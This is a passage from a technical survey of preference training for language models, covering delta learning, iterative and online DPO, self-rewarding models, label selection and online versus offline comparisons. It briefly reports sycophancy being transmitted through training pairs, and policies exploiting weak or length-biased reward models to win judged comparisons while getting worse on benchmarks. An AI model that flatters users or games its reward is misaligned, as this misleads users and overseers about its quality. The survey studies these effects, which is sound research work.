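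This would also explain why filtering failed. Blank and colleagues compared how DPO had changed the model's internal activations with the difference between the two responses in each pair, then removed the pairs that matched most closely. In earlier work, removing 30,000 pairs this way had eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behaviour, but removing 60,000 did not reduce sycophancy. Another method selected the 25,000 delta pairs that should have promoted sycophancy most, but with OLMo 3's training settings they had no more effect than 25,000 random ones. About 75,000 random delta pairs were enough to reproduce the full effect.

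The tests covered only student models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one kind of sycophancy. They suggest that developers should check the behavior of the models that write their pairs, because checking only the pairs can miss the problem.

### Other limits of delta learning

If labels record which model wrote a response, a student can also fit them by learning superficial habits. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how well a single habit predicts the label. If the stronger model uses bullet points in 70% of its responses and the weaker one in 30%, looking only for bullet points identifies the chosen response 70% of the time. In general, the accuracy is 50% plus half the difference between the two frequencies. Adding more pairs from the same two models doesn't make the habit less predictive, because the difference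 stays the same.

They measured such differences in real data. Qwen3-4B's response was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs. Pairs of OLMo 2 models had no such difference in length, but a simple classifier that used only formatting, such as bold text, could still largely tell apart the two models' answers to school mathematics problems. It could do so perfectly for another pair of models.

In experiments by Curci and colleagues, delta learning did worse than judged data. They kept the prompts from an existing dataset, in which an AI judge had ranked responses from many models, and generated new responses with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B. All six models they trained improved on average with the original data. With the new data, three got worse and the other three stayed the same or improved much less. In a separate test, OLMo2-1B-SFT gained an average of 4.8 points with the judged data but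 lost 0.1 with data from single pairs of models.

This result is hard to reconcile with the earlier success on Tülu 3. Geng and colleagues also matched the results of judged data when they trained OLMo 2 7B, whose average score rose from 50.0 to 55.0. The two studies trained different models, used different models to generate responses, and tested on different benchmarks. Neither study shows which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

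Using more models helped somewhat. Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark score, paired responses from different tiers, and labeled the response from the higher tier as chosen. Compared with using a single pair of models, this increased Gemma2-2B's average gain from 0.8 to 2.0 points and improved results for two of the three other models tested. The results were still well below those obtained with a judge.

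A gap in general ability between two models doesn't guarantee that pairs of their responses will be useful for training. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* reports that training Qwen3-8B on pairs from two ZeroSearch models, with the 7B model's responses chosen over the 3B model's, lowered its score on the question-answering benchmark MuSiQue by 1.3 points. The researchers suspect that the two models had learned different things because they had trained on tasks of different difficulty.

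DPO on delta pairs can also fail for reasons unrelated to the labels. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, describe an AMD model that sends each token to 6 of 64 specialised sub-networks, called experts. They ran DPO on the pairs built for OLMo 3's 7B reasoning model, and the result was worse than their supervised model. The same recipe had not caused this decline in a model without experts.

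The trouble came from load balancing, a mechanism that spreads tokens evenly among the experts. Its settings suited earlier stages with much larger learning rates. During DPO, the top-ranked expert changed for 54% of tokens with load balancing on and 5% with it off. With it off, DPO raised the average on 12 benchmarks from 71.6 to 72.7. The IFEval score still fell, from 81.5 to 77.1, as it had for OLMo 3's reasoning model after training on the same kind of pairs.

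### Whether choosing a rule counts as feedback

Feedback on a response ordinarily depends on its content. An answer checker gives feedback in this sense, since a different final answer can produce a different label. A person may have decided what counts as correct by supplying the reference answer, but they did so before any model attempted the problem and did not judge the responses.

Delta learning doesn't meet even this condition. The OLMo 3 developers could have filled in all 125,000 labels before either Qwen model generated a response, and the label stayed the same even if Qwen3-0.6B gave the better answer. The human contribution was the belief that Qwen3-32B generally writes better responses than Qwen3-0.6B. That belief is reasonable, but it is a single judgement about two models, applied 125,000 times. If it counts as human feedback, so does nearly every design decision, including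 the choice of learning rate.

After training candidates for OLMo 3's reasoning models, the developers compared them on benchmarks and then read their outputs in informal "vibe-tests". Their opinions helped decide which finished model to keep, but never entered the DPO loss.

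## Collecting new feedback between and during training runs

The datasets described so far were complete before DPO began. Developers can also keep collecting labels as the model changes, either between training runs or during them. People have time to do the labelling between runs, but usually not during one.

### Llama 3's human rounds

Meta put Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters, through six rounds of training with new human annotations in each. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a round roughly as follows:

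1. Annotators hold conversations with Meta's current models. At each turn they compare two responses, which come from two different models.
2. The developers fit a reward model to all the preference data they have so far.
3. The latest chat model writes 10 to 30 responses to each prompt and the reward model picks the best. The developers fine-tune the pretrained model on these, along with other data.
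4. They run DPO on the fine-tuned model, mostly using the newest preference data.

The annotators' judgements therefore influenced the model twice, through the reward model's choice of examples for fine-tuning and directly through the labels in DPO.

Annotators also rated the strength of each preference on a four-level scale, and the developers trained only on pairs from the top two levels. After choosing, annotators could improve the better response by editing it or telling the model what to change. As the model improved, the developers made the prompts harder and aimed them at its remaining weaknesses.

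The developers used only the latest batches for DPO because the responses in them are closer to what the policy would generate. A reward model can learn something about people's preferences from any comparison, including one between two bad answers by an old model. DPO gains less from old pairs, because lowering the probability of a rejected response achieves little if the policy no longer makes that mistake.

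The match was close but not exact, because the best models from earlier rounds wrote the responses, while DPO trained a newly fine-tuned model. Each DPO run was also offline, with no new labels until it finished.

Meta added a supervised term with a weight of 0.2 to the DPO loss, partly to stop the chosen responses from losing probability. It also left formatting tokens, such as the one that ends a message, out of the loss. These tokens appear in both the chosen and rejected responses, so DPO pushes their probability up and down at the same time. The developers suspected that this conflict was making the model repeat itself at the end of a response or stop abruptly.

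### Iterative DPO

A round takes much less time if a reward model replaces the annotators. This is usually what people mean by iterative DPO, a name that goes back to a 2023 paper by Xu and colleagues. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) describes a typical version, which starts with a policy already trained once with DPO. The policy generates eight responses to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the best and worst become the chosen and rejected responses in a new pair. The policy is trained on these pairs with DPO, and the cycle repeats with the updated policy. The number of responses varies, and *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* used 16.

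*RLHF Workflow* (Dong et al., 2024) describes the judging model as an approximation of human feedback. If that model was trained on human labels, human judgement enters only before the first round, just as it does before the PPO phase in standard RLHF. Iterative DPO also brings back the separate scoring network that DPO was meant to remove, although the network now only ranks responses.

The reference model often changes between rounds too. *AIPO* (2024), for example, updates it each time. This weakens the restraint on drift, even if β stays the same. In the earlier example with two responses and β = 1, the best policy writes A 73% of the time. If that policy becomes the reference model for a second round, the same multiplier applies again, and the best policy writes A 88% of the time, then 95% after a third round. If every run reached its optimum and the reward stayed the same, three rounds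 would produce the same policy as one run with a third of the β.

Mistakes in the reward model build up in the same way. *AIPO* reports that iterative DPO on a model's own responses made its answers long and less informative. A model's best responses to one prompt tend to be very similar in quality and format, and the researchers suspected that this made training on them less reliable.

More rounds of iterative DPO can make a model worse. In *TPMM-DPO* (2026), a model's win rate against GPT-4.1-nano, corrected for length, peaked at 28.7% after two rounds of ordinary iterative DPO and fell to 23.4% after the third. Using an average of the earlier models as the reference model raised the third-round result to 31.6%, and using learned weights in that average raised it to 38.8%. This suggests that the choice of reference model caused at least part of the decline.

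### Models that judge their own responses

The policy can also judge responses. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples from Open Assistant, a public dataset, and 1,630 examples of how to grade a response. A model wrote the assessments in the grading examples, but the researchers kept only those that agreed with human rankings of the same responses.

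Each round then went as follows:

1. A separate model, which stayed the same throughout, wrote new prompts.
2. The policy wrote four responses to each prompt.
3. The same policy graded each response from 0 to 5, adding points for qualities such as relevance and clarity. It did this three times, and the software averaged the grades.
4. The responses with the highest and lowest averages became a pair, unless they were tied.
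5. DPO trained the policy on the pairs.

The first round produced 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. When GPT-4 compared the first-round model with the fine-tuned model it was trained from, it preferred the first-round model in 55.5% of comparisons and the fine-tuned model in 11.7%, with the rest tied. The second-round model won 47.7% of its comparisons with the first-round model and lost 12.5%. The score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.9% to 15.4% after the first round and 20.4% after the second. Mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve, and Yuan and colleagues think the method mainly helps a model make better use of its existing knowledge. They also report that the model became a better judge over the rounds, but they expect that effect to level off.

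A DPO-trained policy can also judge its own outputs, using its implicit reward. *SAIL* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) applied this to image generators, first training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50,000 pairs of images labelled by people. In each later round, the model generated eight images per prompt and used its implicit reward to pick the best and worst. *SAIL* mixed some of the human-labelled pairs back in to keep the model from drifting away from them. After three rounds, the model scored higher on seven of eight automatic measures than a version trained with DPO on about 800,000 human-labelled pairs.

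Labels from the implicit reward can't correct the model's estimate of what people like, because they come from that estimate. They can only apply it to new images and reinforce it, including any mistakes.

### Online DPO

Online DPO shortens the round to a single update of the weights. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, describe these steps:

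1. The software draws a batch of prompts. Guo and colleagues used 128.
2. The current policy writes two responses to each.
3. An AI judge compares the two responses in both orders, and the software averages the results to decide which one is chosen.
4. The DPO loss changes the policy's weights, and the changed policy writes the responses for the next batch.

The policy was the smallest PaLM 2 model, and the judge was the much larger PaLM 2 model that Lee and colleagues had used for RLAIF. The supervised model remained the reference model throughout training, so the constraint on the policy's drift from it did not loosen, as it can in iterative DPO.

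When the policy writes its own training data, its weights affect the loss both through the probabilities of the two responses and through which responses the policy writes. Guo and colleagues ignore the second effect and treat the responses and label as fixed. Each update is then the same calculation as in standard DPO, applied to a pair generated moments earlier.

Developers can change what a prompted judge rewards by changing its instructions. When the researchers told the judge to prefer shorter responses, the average length fell from about 120 tokens to about 40, and the responses were still better than the supervised model's. Making the same change with a reward model would have required new labels and retraining.

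Mistral AI used online DPO for its Ministral 3 models, which have 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes two samples per prompt from the current policy, at a temperature of 0.7. A pairwise reward model reads the conversation and both responses, and predicts which one is preferred. The developers use its probability p instead of a plain verdict. In its simplest form, a loss of this kind is

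loss = −p · log σ(margin) − (1 − p) · log σ(−margin)

where the margin is the first response's implicit reward minus the second's. If p is 1, this is the standard DPO loss. The weight in the gradient becomes p − σ(margin), so at a margin of zero it is 0.4 for a pair with p = 0.9 but only 0.05 for one with p = 0.55. Training also stops widening the margin at log(p / (1 − p)), which is 2.2 for the first pair and 0.2 for the second. A near-tie therefore has little effect on the policy, unlike in standard DPO. This works only if the probabilities are realistic, and the developers adjusted the reward model's temperature to calibrate them.

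A response that gets stuck in an endless loop automatically loses, regardless of its reward model score. A fixed dataset can easily miss this fault, because responses from other models may not contain it. In online DPO the policy produces its own loops, and training makes them less likely.

The developers also let the policy run tools while it generates responses, which improved its tool use. For the reasoning models, online DPO comes last, after supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with GRPO. The software removes the model's thinking before sending a response to the reward model, so the reasoning does not directly influence the label.

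### A small budget of labels during the run

In principle, people could replace the judge in online DPO, but Guo and colleagues call this "prohibitively expensive". With 128 pairs per batch, 1,000 updates need 128,000 labels, which would cost about $86,000 at the 67 cents per label that Lee and colleagues estimated. Human labeling would also slow training. If a team of annotators needed ten minutes for each batch, 1,000 updates would take about a week, and the training hardware would be idle for most of it. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) gives expense as the reason that developers send data to annotators in batches instead.

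*D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) proposes using a small number of new labels to keep a reward model up to date and having the reward model label everything else. For most of the run, the policy writes pairs of responses, the reward model ranks each pair and DPO trains the policy on the results. At intervals, an annotator labels the recent pairs whose two responses had the closest scores, and these labels are used to update both the reward model and the policy. In one experiment, the annotator labelled 4,000 pairs during the run and the reward model labelled 64,000.

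The updates matter because a fixed reward model can become useless as the policy changes. In two of the four synthetic tasks, the accuracy of a fixed reward model trained on 50,000 labels fell sharply, at some points to chance. D2PO's reward model stayed above chance with far fewer labels. In a task that rewarded the use of certain words, D2PO needed 100 new labels to reach a score that took 300 without the reward model's extra labels, but it had no clear advantage in arithmetic.

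Singhal and colleagues also tried replacing the separate reward model with the policy's implicit reward. This gave the best result on one task but did poorly on another, and training failed on the remaining two. They suspect that training on its own noisy labels made the policy worse at judging responses. Yuan's self-rewarding model did better, but it graded responses by following written instructions and trained for only two rounds of DPO.

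The D2PO experiments used a formula, GPT-4 or another reward model as the annotator, and no human labels. A run with 500 labels from GPT-4 cost $60, and the same number of human labels at Lee's price would have cost about $335, so a budget of this size is affordable. It is less certain that 500 labels are enough to train a useful chat model. D2PO improved the reward it was training for, but its results on AlpacaEval 2 showed no consistent pattern.

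### Choosing which pairs to label

If labels are scarce, it seems sensible to use them on the most informative pairs, an approach called active selection. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues that these are the near-ties, since a label adds little information when one response would win 95% of the time. But people also disagree most on near-ties, and Llama 3's developers discarded pairs with only a slight preference. The best pairs to label are probably those that the model can't rank but a person easily can.

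*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) selects response pairs for labeling by their likely effect on the model. In each round, the latest policy generates new pairs. For each pair, the method computes the gradient of the difference between the two implicit rewards, which shows how the pair would change the weights. It then selects pairs whose gradients are large in directions that earlier choices have not covered. People label these pairs, and DPO trains the model on them before the next round.

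The method selects pairs in batches, because choosing one at a time would require recomputing every gradient and retraining the model after each label. It also scales all gradients to the same length, because longer responses tend to have smaller gradients and the method would otherwise favour short ones. Lin and colleagues report that it outperforms earlier selection methods.

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, doubt that selecting which response pairs to label is worthwhile in online DPO. They compared random pairs with a method that first picks the prompts on which the policy is most uncertain and then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. Reward models and GPT-5 models supplied the labels. Selection brought no consistent gain in win rate, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. They think a policy's own responses are already so relevant to its training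 that a random sample works well.

Active selection did help in one fragile case. When Gemma-2B was trained to be harmless, random selection sometimes ruined the model, and benchmark scores fell by about 10 points on average. With active selection, the scores barely changed. In some runs, judge quality was a bigger problem than selection. With a weak reward model as judge, policies often won more than 90% of comparisons scored by that same model while losing over 10 points on general benchmarks.

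These results cover models with up to 7 billion parameters and a single selection method, which prioritises wide gaps over near-ties. *ActiveUltraFeedback* found that other methods improved the trained models when the labelling budget was limited. It used selection to build datasets for later training, and random pairs in such datasets may be less relevant to the policy than its own fresh responses. Using twenty times the computing time could also be worthwhile if each label required an expert, but only if selection reduced the number of labels, which it did not do in Oh's experiments.

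Another option is to divide the labeling. In *CoAct* (2026), the model labels some of its own pairs in each round, and an outside annotator labels a selected few.

### Users as annotators

Chatbot users could supply labels without anyone hiring them. ChatGPT sometimes shows two responses to the same question and asks the user to pick one. Users know what they wanted to find out, and often know more about the subject than a hired annotator. But they have no particular reason to choose carefully, and some will click either response just to continue. A company can't easily check them by inserting questions with known answers, because users decide what to ask.

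Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest taking the two responses from different models, one of them better than the other. Careful users should then prefer the better model more often than careless ones. Their formula is

P(user picks the better model) = ½ + η · (μ − ½)

where μ is how often a careful user would pick the better model and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the better model in about 37 of 50 comparisons, and a user who clicks at random picks it in about 25. A statistical procedure estimates everyone's attentiveness from their choices, and DPO trains only on labels from the more attentive users.

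The test used 400 simulated users with 50 labels each. A reward model determined their careful choices, and the rest were random. In four experiments, dropping the least attentive fifth of users raised the trained model's win rate against the starting model by 1 to 6 percentage points, for example from 63% to 67%. Filtering did not help when both responses came from the same model, because careful and careless users then pick each source equally often.

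Real users would be harder to sort. The method assumes that all careful users prefer the better model equally often, so a careful user who consistently prefers the other model's style looks careless. Removing such users makes the labels more uniform and moves the dataset closer to delta learning, where the stronger model's response is always labeled as preferred. Attentiveness may also vary within a single person, as Cai and Li point out, since people probably read long responses less carefully.

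Users submit labels continually, but these labels concern models the company has already released. In Cai and Li's procedure, filtering comes before DPO, which then trains on a fixed dataset.

The table sets out who or what provides the feedback in each arrangement, and when:

| Arrangement | Who wrote the responses? | Who or what ordered them? | When? | What carries the judgement to the weights? |
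|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Recent Llama models | Human annotators | Between runs, in six rounds | DPO labels, and a reward model that picks examples for fine-tuning |
| Iterative DPO | The latest policy | A reward model | Between runs | DPO labels |
| Self-rewarding | The latest policy | The same policy | Between runs | DPO labels |
| Online DPO (Guo and colleagues) | The current policy | An AI judge | At every update | DPO labels |
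| Ministral 3 | The current policy | A pairwise reward model, and a rule for loops | During the run | Probabilities in the DPO loss |
| D2PO | The current policy | A reward model, and an annotator for a few pairs (simulated in the tests) | During the run, with the annotator's labels at intervals | DPO labels |
| ActiveDPO | The latest policy | Human annotators, for selected pairs | Between runs | DPO labels |
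| Users as annotators | Two different models | Users (simulated in the tests) | Before the run | DPO labels, after filtering |

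## Whether fresh responses and fresh labels beat a fixed dataset

During training, developers can supplement a fixed dataset by having the policy write new responses and scoring them with an existing reward model or answer checker, or by asking people to judge new responses. Only the second adds human feedback. Nearly all the experiments that compare online with offline training use a reward model or answer checker, so they show little about the value of further human labels.

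### Fresh responses with the same labels

In 2024, Tang and colleagues compared online and offline training while changing as little else as possible. They used IPO, a close relative of DPO whose loss pulls the margin towards a fixed target, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The offline runs trained on stored responses from four datasets: OpenAI's Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, Anthropic's harmlessness dialogues, and votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. In the online runs, the policy wrote both responses, and a preference model trained on the same labelled pairs as the offline runs picked the better one.

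The labels in this experiment came from a model, not from people. The researchers trained this "golden" model, which had 11 billion parameters, on the original human labels. They used it to relabel every pair and later to judge the finished policies, most of which had 770 million parameters.

At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the online policies generally did better, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. The advantage was large for summaries and helpfulness and smaller for the other two. The researchers tried several learning rates, values of β and training lengths for offline training but used only one configuration for the online runs, so offline training had more chances to do well.

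Lanchantin and colleagues varied how often they updated the model that wrote the responses. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and ran separate experiments on mathematics problems and ordinary user requests. An answer checker ranked the mathematics responses, and Athene-RM-8B, a publicly available reward model, scored the others. They also tested GRPO, a method related to PPO that compares each response's score with its group's average.

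| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 steps | 58.9 | Too unstable |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| Online DPO, refreshed every step | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 |

The standard errors on Math500 are between 1 and 2 points, so the last four rows of that column are practically equal. Training on responses up to 100 updates old did not hurt performance in mathematics. It did hurt performance on the user requests, perhaps because that experiment had only 1,000 prompts and went through all of them every 32 steps.

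The offline and online DPO runs in this study used the same scorers, so the offline labels were no worse. The starting model had written the offline responses. The main difference was that these responses stayed the same while the policy changed.

The 30-point lead on AlpacaEval probably overstates the benefit. Athene-RM-8B gives higher scores to long answers, and responses grew longer in the online and semi-online runs. AlpacaEval corrects for length, and the researchers also adjusted for it when they chose which version of each model to keep, but these corrections may not remove the whole effect. The lead was smaller on Arena Hard with GPT-4o as judge, where offline DPO scored 38.2, online DPO 50.4 and GRPO 54.3. All these results come from one starting model.

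Training on fresh responses also reinforces whatever the scorer rewards. Online DPO on user requests alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on both kinds of prompt, each with its own scorer, produced a score of 57.3.

Online DPO may also avoid some likelihood displacement. The researchers added a supervised term, one of the usual remedies, to their online and semi-online mathematics runs, and it did not help. They think this is because the chosen responses were not losing much probability anyway.

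### The puzzle of the reward model

It is odd that Tang's online runs won, because their preference model contained no information about people's tastes beyond what was in the offline dataset. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) frames this puzzle using the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory by which processing data can lose information about its source but cannot add any. A reward model fitted to 10,000 labels therefore contains at most as much information about the labellers as the labels do, and responses that the policy writes afterwards add none.

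Swamy and colleagues also prove that online and offline training should produce equally good policies under ideal conditions. These include perfect optimisation, and a policy and a reward model that can express exactly the same set of reward functions. In practice, at least one of the conditions must fail.

This puzzle concerns online runs like Tang's, in which the scorer learned only from the pairs that the offline policy also had. Other online runs draw on additional information. An answer checker compares each new solution with a reference answer, and Athene-RM-8B had learned from data outside Lanchantin's experiment.

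Tang and colleagues tested five explanations for online training's advantage over offline training and found little support for most of them. The first was that an online run uses a much wider variety of responses than a fixed dataset contains. To test this, they saved all the pairs from an online run, about 128,000, shuffled them and used them for offline training. Training on the pairs in their original order would have reproduced the online run exactly. The shuffled pairs gave little improvement over ordinary offline training, except on the Chatbot Arena data, where they came close to the online result. Light shuffling did not hurt performance, which fits Lanchantin's finding that slightly old responses work well.

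The quality of the responses didn't explain the gap either. Offline training barely improved on the starting model even when both responses in each pair came from the finished online policy, which was much better than the starting model. Larger policies didn't close the gap, though it narrowed slowly as they grew to 11 billion parameters.

Their fourth test replaced IPO with plain supervised training on the better response of each pair. The gap remained, again except on Chatbot Arena. With this loss, though, the shuffled online pairs matched the online run, so variety may matter more for some losses than others.

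A separate preference model judged responses better than a policy did, which was the remaining possible explanation for the online policies' advantage. But policies that ranked the dataset's pairs more accurately did not write better responses. The online policies ranked fewer than half of those pairs correctly and still wrote better responses than the offline policies, which ranked 60% to 70% correctly.

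Offline training did improve when the starting model wrote at least one response in each pair. Tang and colleagues conclude that on-policy sampling itself is the key factor. A preference model trained on old labels can score the policy's new responses, including mistakes that may not appear in the stored ones.

### The case for an explicit preference model

In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) agree that on-policy responses matter but argue that earlier work overlooked the preference model. Iterative DPO uses a separate, explicit preference model, while standard DPO has only its implicit reward.

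One experiment compared an explicit reward model with a DPO policy on dialogues from Anthropic's dataset, using about 4,700 training prompts. A separate reward model built from Mistral-7B labelled the response pairs, and its preference probabilities were treated as the true ones. The explicit model and the DPO policy started from the same Pythia checkpoint and learned from the same pairs with the same optimiser, learning rate and batch size. The explicit model's probabilities were closer to the true ones, and it was better at picking out the best and worst of up to 16 new responses to a prompt.

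If iterative DPO's advantage comes from the explicit model, that model should also help a policy that never generates a new response. Zhang and colleagues tested this with DP3O, a method whose training target for each stored pair blends the original label with the explicit model's estimate of the probability that the chosen response wins. If that estimate is 70% and the two are weighted equally, the target is 85%, and training stops widening the margin at about 1.7.

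The table gives the results for Pythia-2.8B. The win rate is the average of two win rates, one against the starting model's responses and one against the dataset's chosen responses.

| Method | Average win rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO, after three rounds | 72.7% | 2.67 hours |

DP3O took 42% less time than iterative DPO but 68% longer than offline DPO. Zhang and colleagues call its performance comparable to iterative DPO's, but in this table it closes only half of the gap between offline and iterative DPO. That half is a rough measure of how much the explicit model contributes, and fresh responses are the most likely explanation for the rest. Results were worse when the researchers took the probabilities from an implicit model instead, which supports their view that the kind of preference model matters,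 not just the softer labels.

Earlier results also suggest that the use of an explicit preference model does not fully explain the advantage of online training. Explicit preference models labeled the shuffled pairs in Tang's experiment and the pairs for user requests in Lanchantin's offline run, but training on these pairs still produced worse results than online training.

DP3O's gains were smaller on larger models trained with UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2, Mistral-7B scored 17.6% with DP3O and 15.1% with DPO, and Llama-3-8B scored 19.3% with DP3O and 18.2% with DPO.

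Swamy and colleagues propose that an explicit reward model learns more from the same labels because judging is often simpler than writing, much as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving one. A limited number of labels may be enough to learn a simple judge but not to learn a good writer directly. Reinforcement learning then searches only among the policies that are best according to some simple judge, a much smaller set than all possible policies. They found less evidence against this explanation than against the others they tested, which included better control of drift and a purely computational benefit from on-policy sampling.

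Zhang and colleagues flipped preference labels at random and trained implicit and explicit reward models on them. The implicit model memorised the random labels completely, while the explicit one did no better than guessing. An explicit model is less able to fit noise because its score comes from a single small layer, while an implicit reward depends on the probabilities of the whole vocabulary at every token.

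A third account, in *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025), draws on prospect theory, which behavioural economists use to describe how people misjudge probabilities when they gamble. People tend to overrate the chance of extreme outcomes. For example, they might treat a 20% chance of the top prize as if it were 30%. Liu and colleagues argue that training should sample responses in the proportions people perceive, and that a policy's own responses come closer to those proportions than random stored ones do.

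They then changed the loss to imitate this perception on any data. Every few training steps, a copy of the recent policy replaces the reference model. The loss also limits how much a token can contribute when the policy's probability for it has moved too far from the reference model's, with different limits for rises and falls. With ordinary losses, online training of Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as offline training did. With the changed loss, offline training on the same stored responses matched online training.

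The psychology behind this is speculative, since the researchers assume that people misjudge a language model's responses in the way they misjudge bets. The training result doesn't depend on that assumption, but it does require the stored responses to be fairly probable under the starting model. Tang and colleagues had also found it useful for the stored responses to be close to the model's own, so both studies suggest that a fixed dataset can do well if it resembles what the policy would write.

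### When responses from other models work better

Some models gain little from their own responses. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, ran DPO on three models with two kinds of pairs. One kind came from UltraFeedback, whose responses other models had written, and the other came from the model in training. A small preference model called PairRM labelled both kinds, so the labels followed the same taste. The scores are from AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length:

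| Model | Before DPO | After DPO on other models' responses | After DPO on its own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 |
| Zephyr-7B's supervised model | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 |
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

Llama-3 gained three times as much from its own responses as from other models', while Phi-2 hardly improved with either. Zephyr gained less than half as much from its own responses as from other models' in a first round of training. But after a first round on other models' responses, a second round on its own raised Zephyr's score to 33.3, compared with 23.8 for another round on UltraFeedback.

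Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. At first, a model needs varied responses to learn what the judge prefers, and its own responses aren't varied enough. Later it needs high-quality responses, and by then its own may be the better source. Experiments on three models suggested this account, which they then tested on two more model families, Qwen and Pythia.

*InCo-DPO* (2025) reports a similar split. Mistral-Base, which had received little training as an assistant, did much better with pairs from the far stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct than with its own. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, already trained to follow instructions, did better with their own. A developer with a weak starting model may therefore do better to begin with a public dataset. Lanchantin's large gains from fresh responses came from an already well-trained model.

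Which source works better also depends on the task. Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same number of pairs from each source and compared AlpacaEval 2 results by type of request. Training on the model's own responses gave a win rate 5.7 points higher in mathematics and 7.0 points higher in coding, but 2.9 points lower in creative writing and 3.3 points lower in personal recommendations. Overall, the two sources were almost equal, at 27.3% for the model's own responses and 27.9% for the others. Mathematics and coding have right or wrong answers, so a model can learn from its own errors. For open-ended requests, responses from several models offer a wider range of styles to compare.

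Li and Khashabi had the starting model write all the responses before training, so the responses were on-policy in the looser sense but the training was offline. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also treats the on-policy/off-policy and online/offline distinctions as related but not identical. Refreshing the responses during training, which Lanchantin and colleagues found beneficial, could help even where the model's own responses have no advantage at the start.

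Mixing the sources worked better than using either alone. Li and Khashabi drew responses from both with equal probability and reached 29.4%. With a weaker starting model, Tülu 3's supervised model, the mixture scored 20.6%, compared with 15.2% for the model's own responses and 14.2% for the other source. *AIR* (2025) tested mixtures on the same Tülu model and got the best results when every pair contained one response from that model and one from another. These pairs beat pairs from outside models by 1.4 points and pairs of the model's own responses by 2.6. Each of these pairs contrasts the policy's own answer with another model's and meets Tang's condition that at least one response should come from the starting model.

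### Fresh labels

Fresh responses are only as useful as the scorer, however many the policy generates. In Tang's online runs, the preference model became less accurate as the policy changed, as did fixed reward models in some of the D2PO experiments. A scorer that is poor from the start can make the policy much worse, as Zhang and colleagues show. When each label had a 45% chance of being flipped, offline DPO had an average win rate of 37.6%, but three rounds of iterative DPO lowered it to 11.3%. New labels could correct such a scorer.

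*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) tested how much fresh labels help. The Google DeepMind study used a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and 200,000 training prompts. Its baseline, called offline RLHF, collects all its labels on the starting model's responses, fits a reward model and then trains the policy against it. The policy generates new responses throughout that last phase, so both the baseline and the paper's new method have fresh responses, but only the new method has fresh labels.

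The new method repeats these steps:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. A hundred small networks attached to the reward model each predict which response would win in every possible pair. For each prompt, the software selects the pair on which their predictions differ most.
3. A judge chooses between the two responses.
4. The choices update the reward model, and the reward model's scores then update the policy.

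Step 2 is meant to avoid wasting labels. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the networks disagreed least about "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. They disagreed most about "positive" and "Neutral", which are different answers, so a label would show which one is preferred.

The new method matched the baseline trained on 200,000 labels while using fewer than 20,000. At Lee's price for human labels, the labels would cost about $13,000 instead of $134,000.

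But a simulator made these choices, not people. It was a reward model built from Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It used the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the scores of two responses into a probability, then drew the choice at random. The same simulator evaluated the finished models. Its choices are noisy, but they all come from one unchanging set of scores, whereas human annotators differ in taste, so the savings might be smaller with real labels.

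The tenfold saving can't be credited to fresh labels alone, because the full method also changed how pairs were picked and added a small constant to every training signal. A version that collected labels during training but picked pairs at random also did much better than the baseline, though not as well as the full method. Both versions add the constant because earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed.

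The paper's larger figure, a 1,000-fold saving in labels, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted curves to their results and extended them until a million labels for the new method matched a billion for the baseline. A billion is 5,000 times as many labels as any of their runs used.

The method is also not DPO, because it keeps a separate reward model and updates the policy with a variant of REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. The researchers also tried updating the policy from the new labels without a reward model, which is closer to online DPO with a live annotator. The best result from this approach was somewhat better than the baseline but well short of their main method. This suggests that fresh labels can help a method like DPO, but that each label helps more with a reward model, as it did in one of the D2PO tasks.

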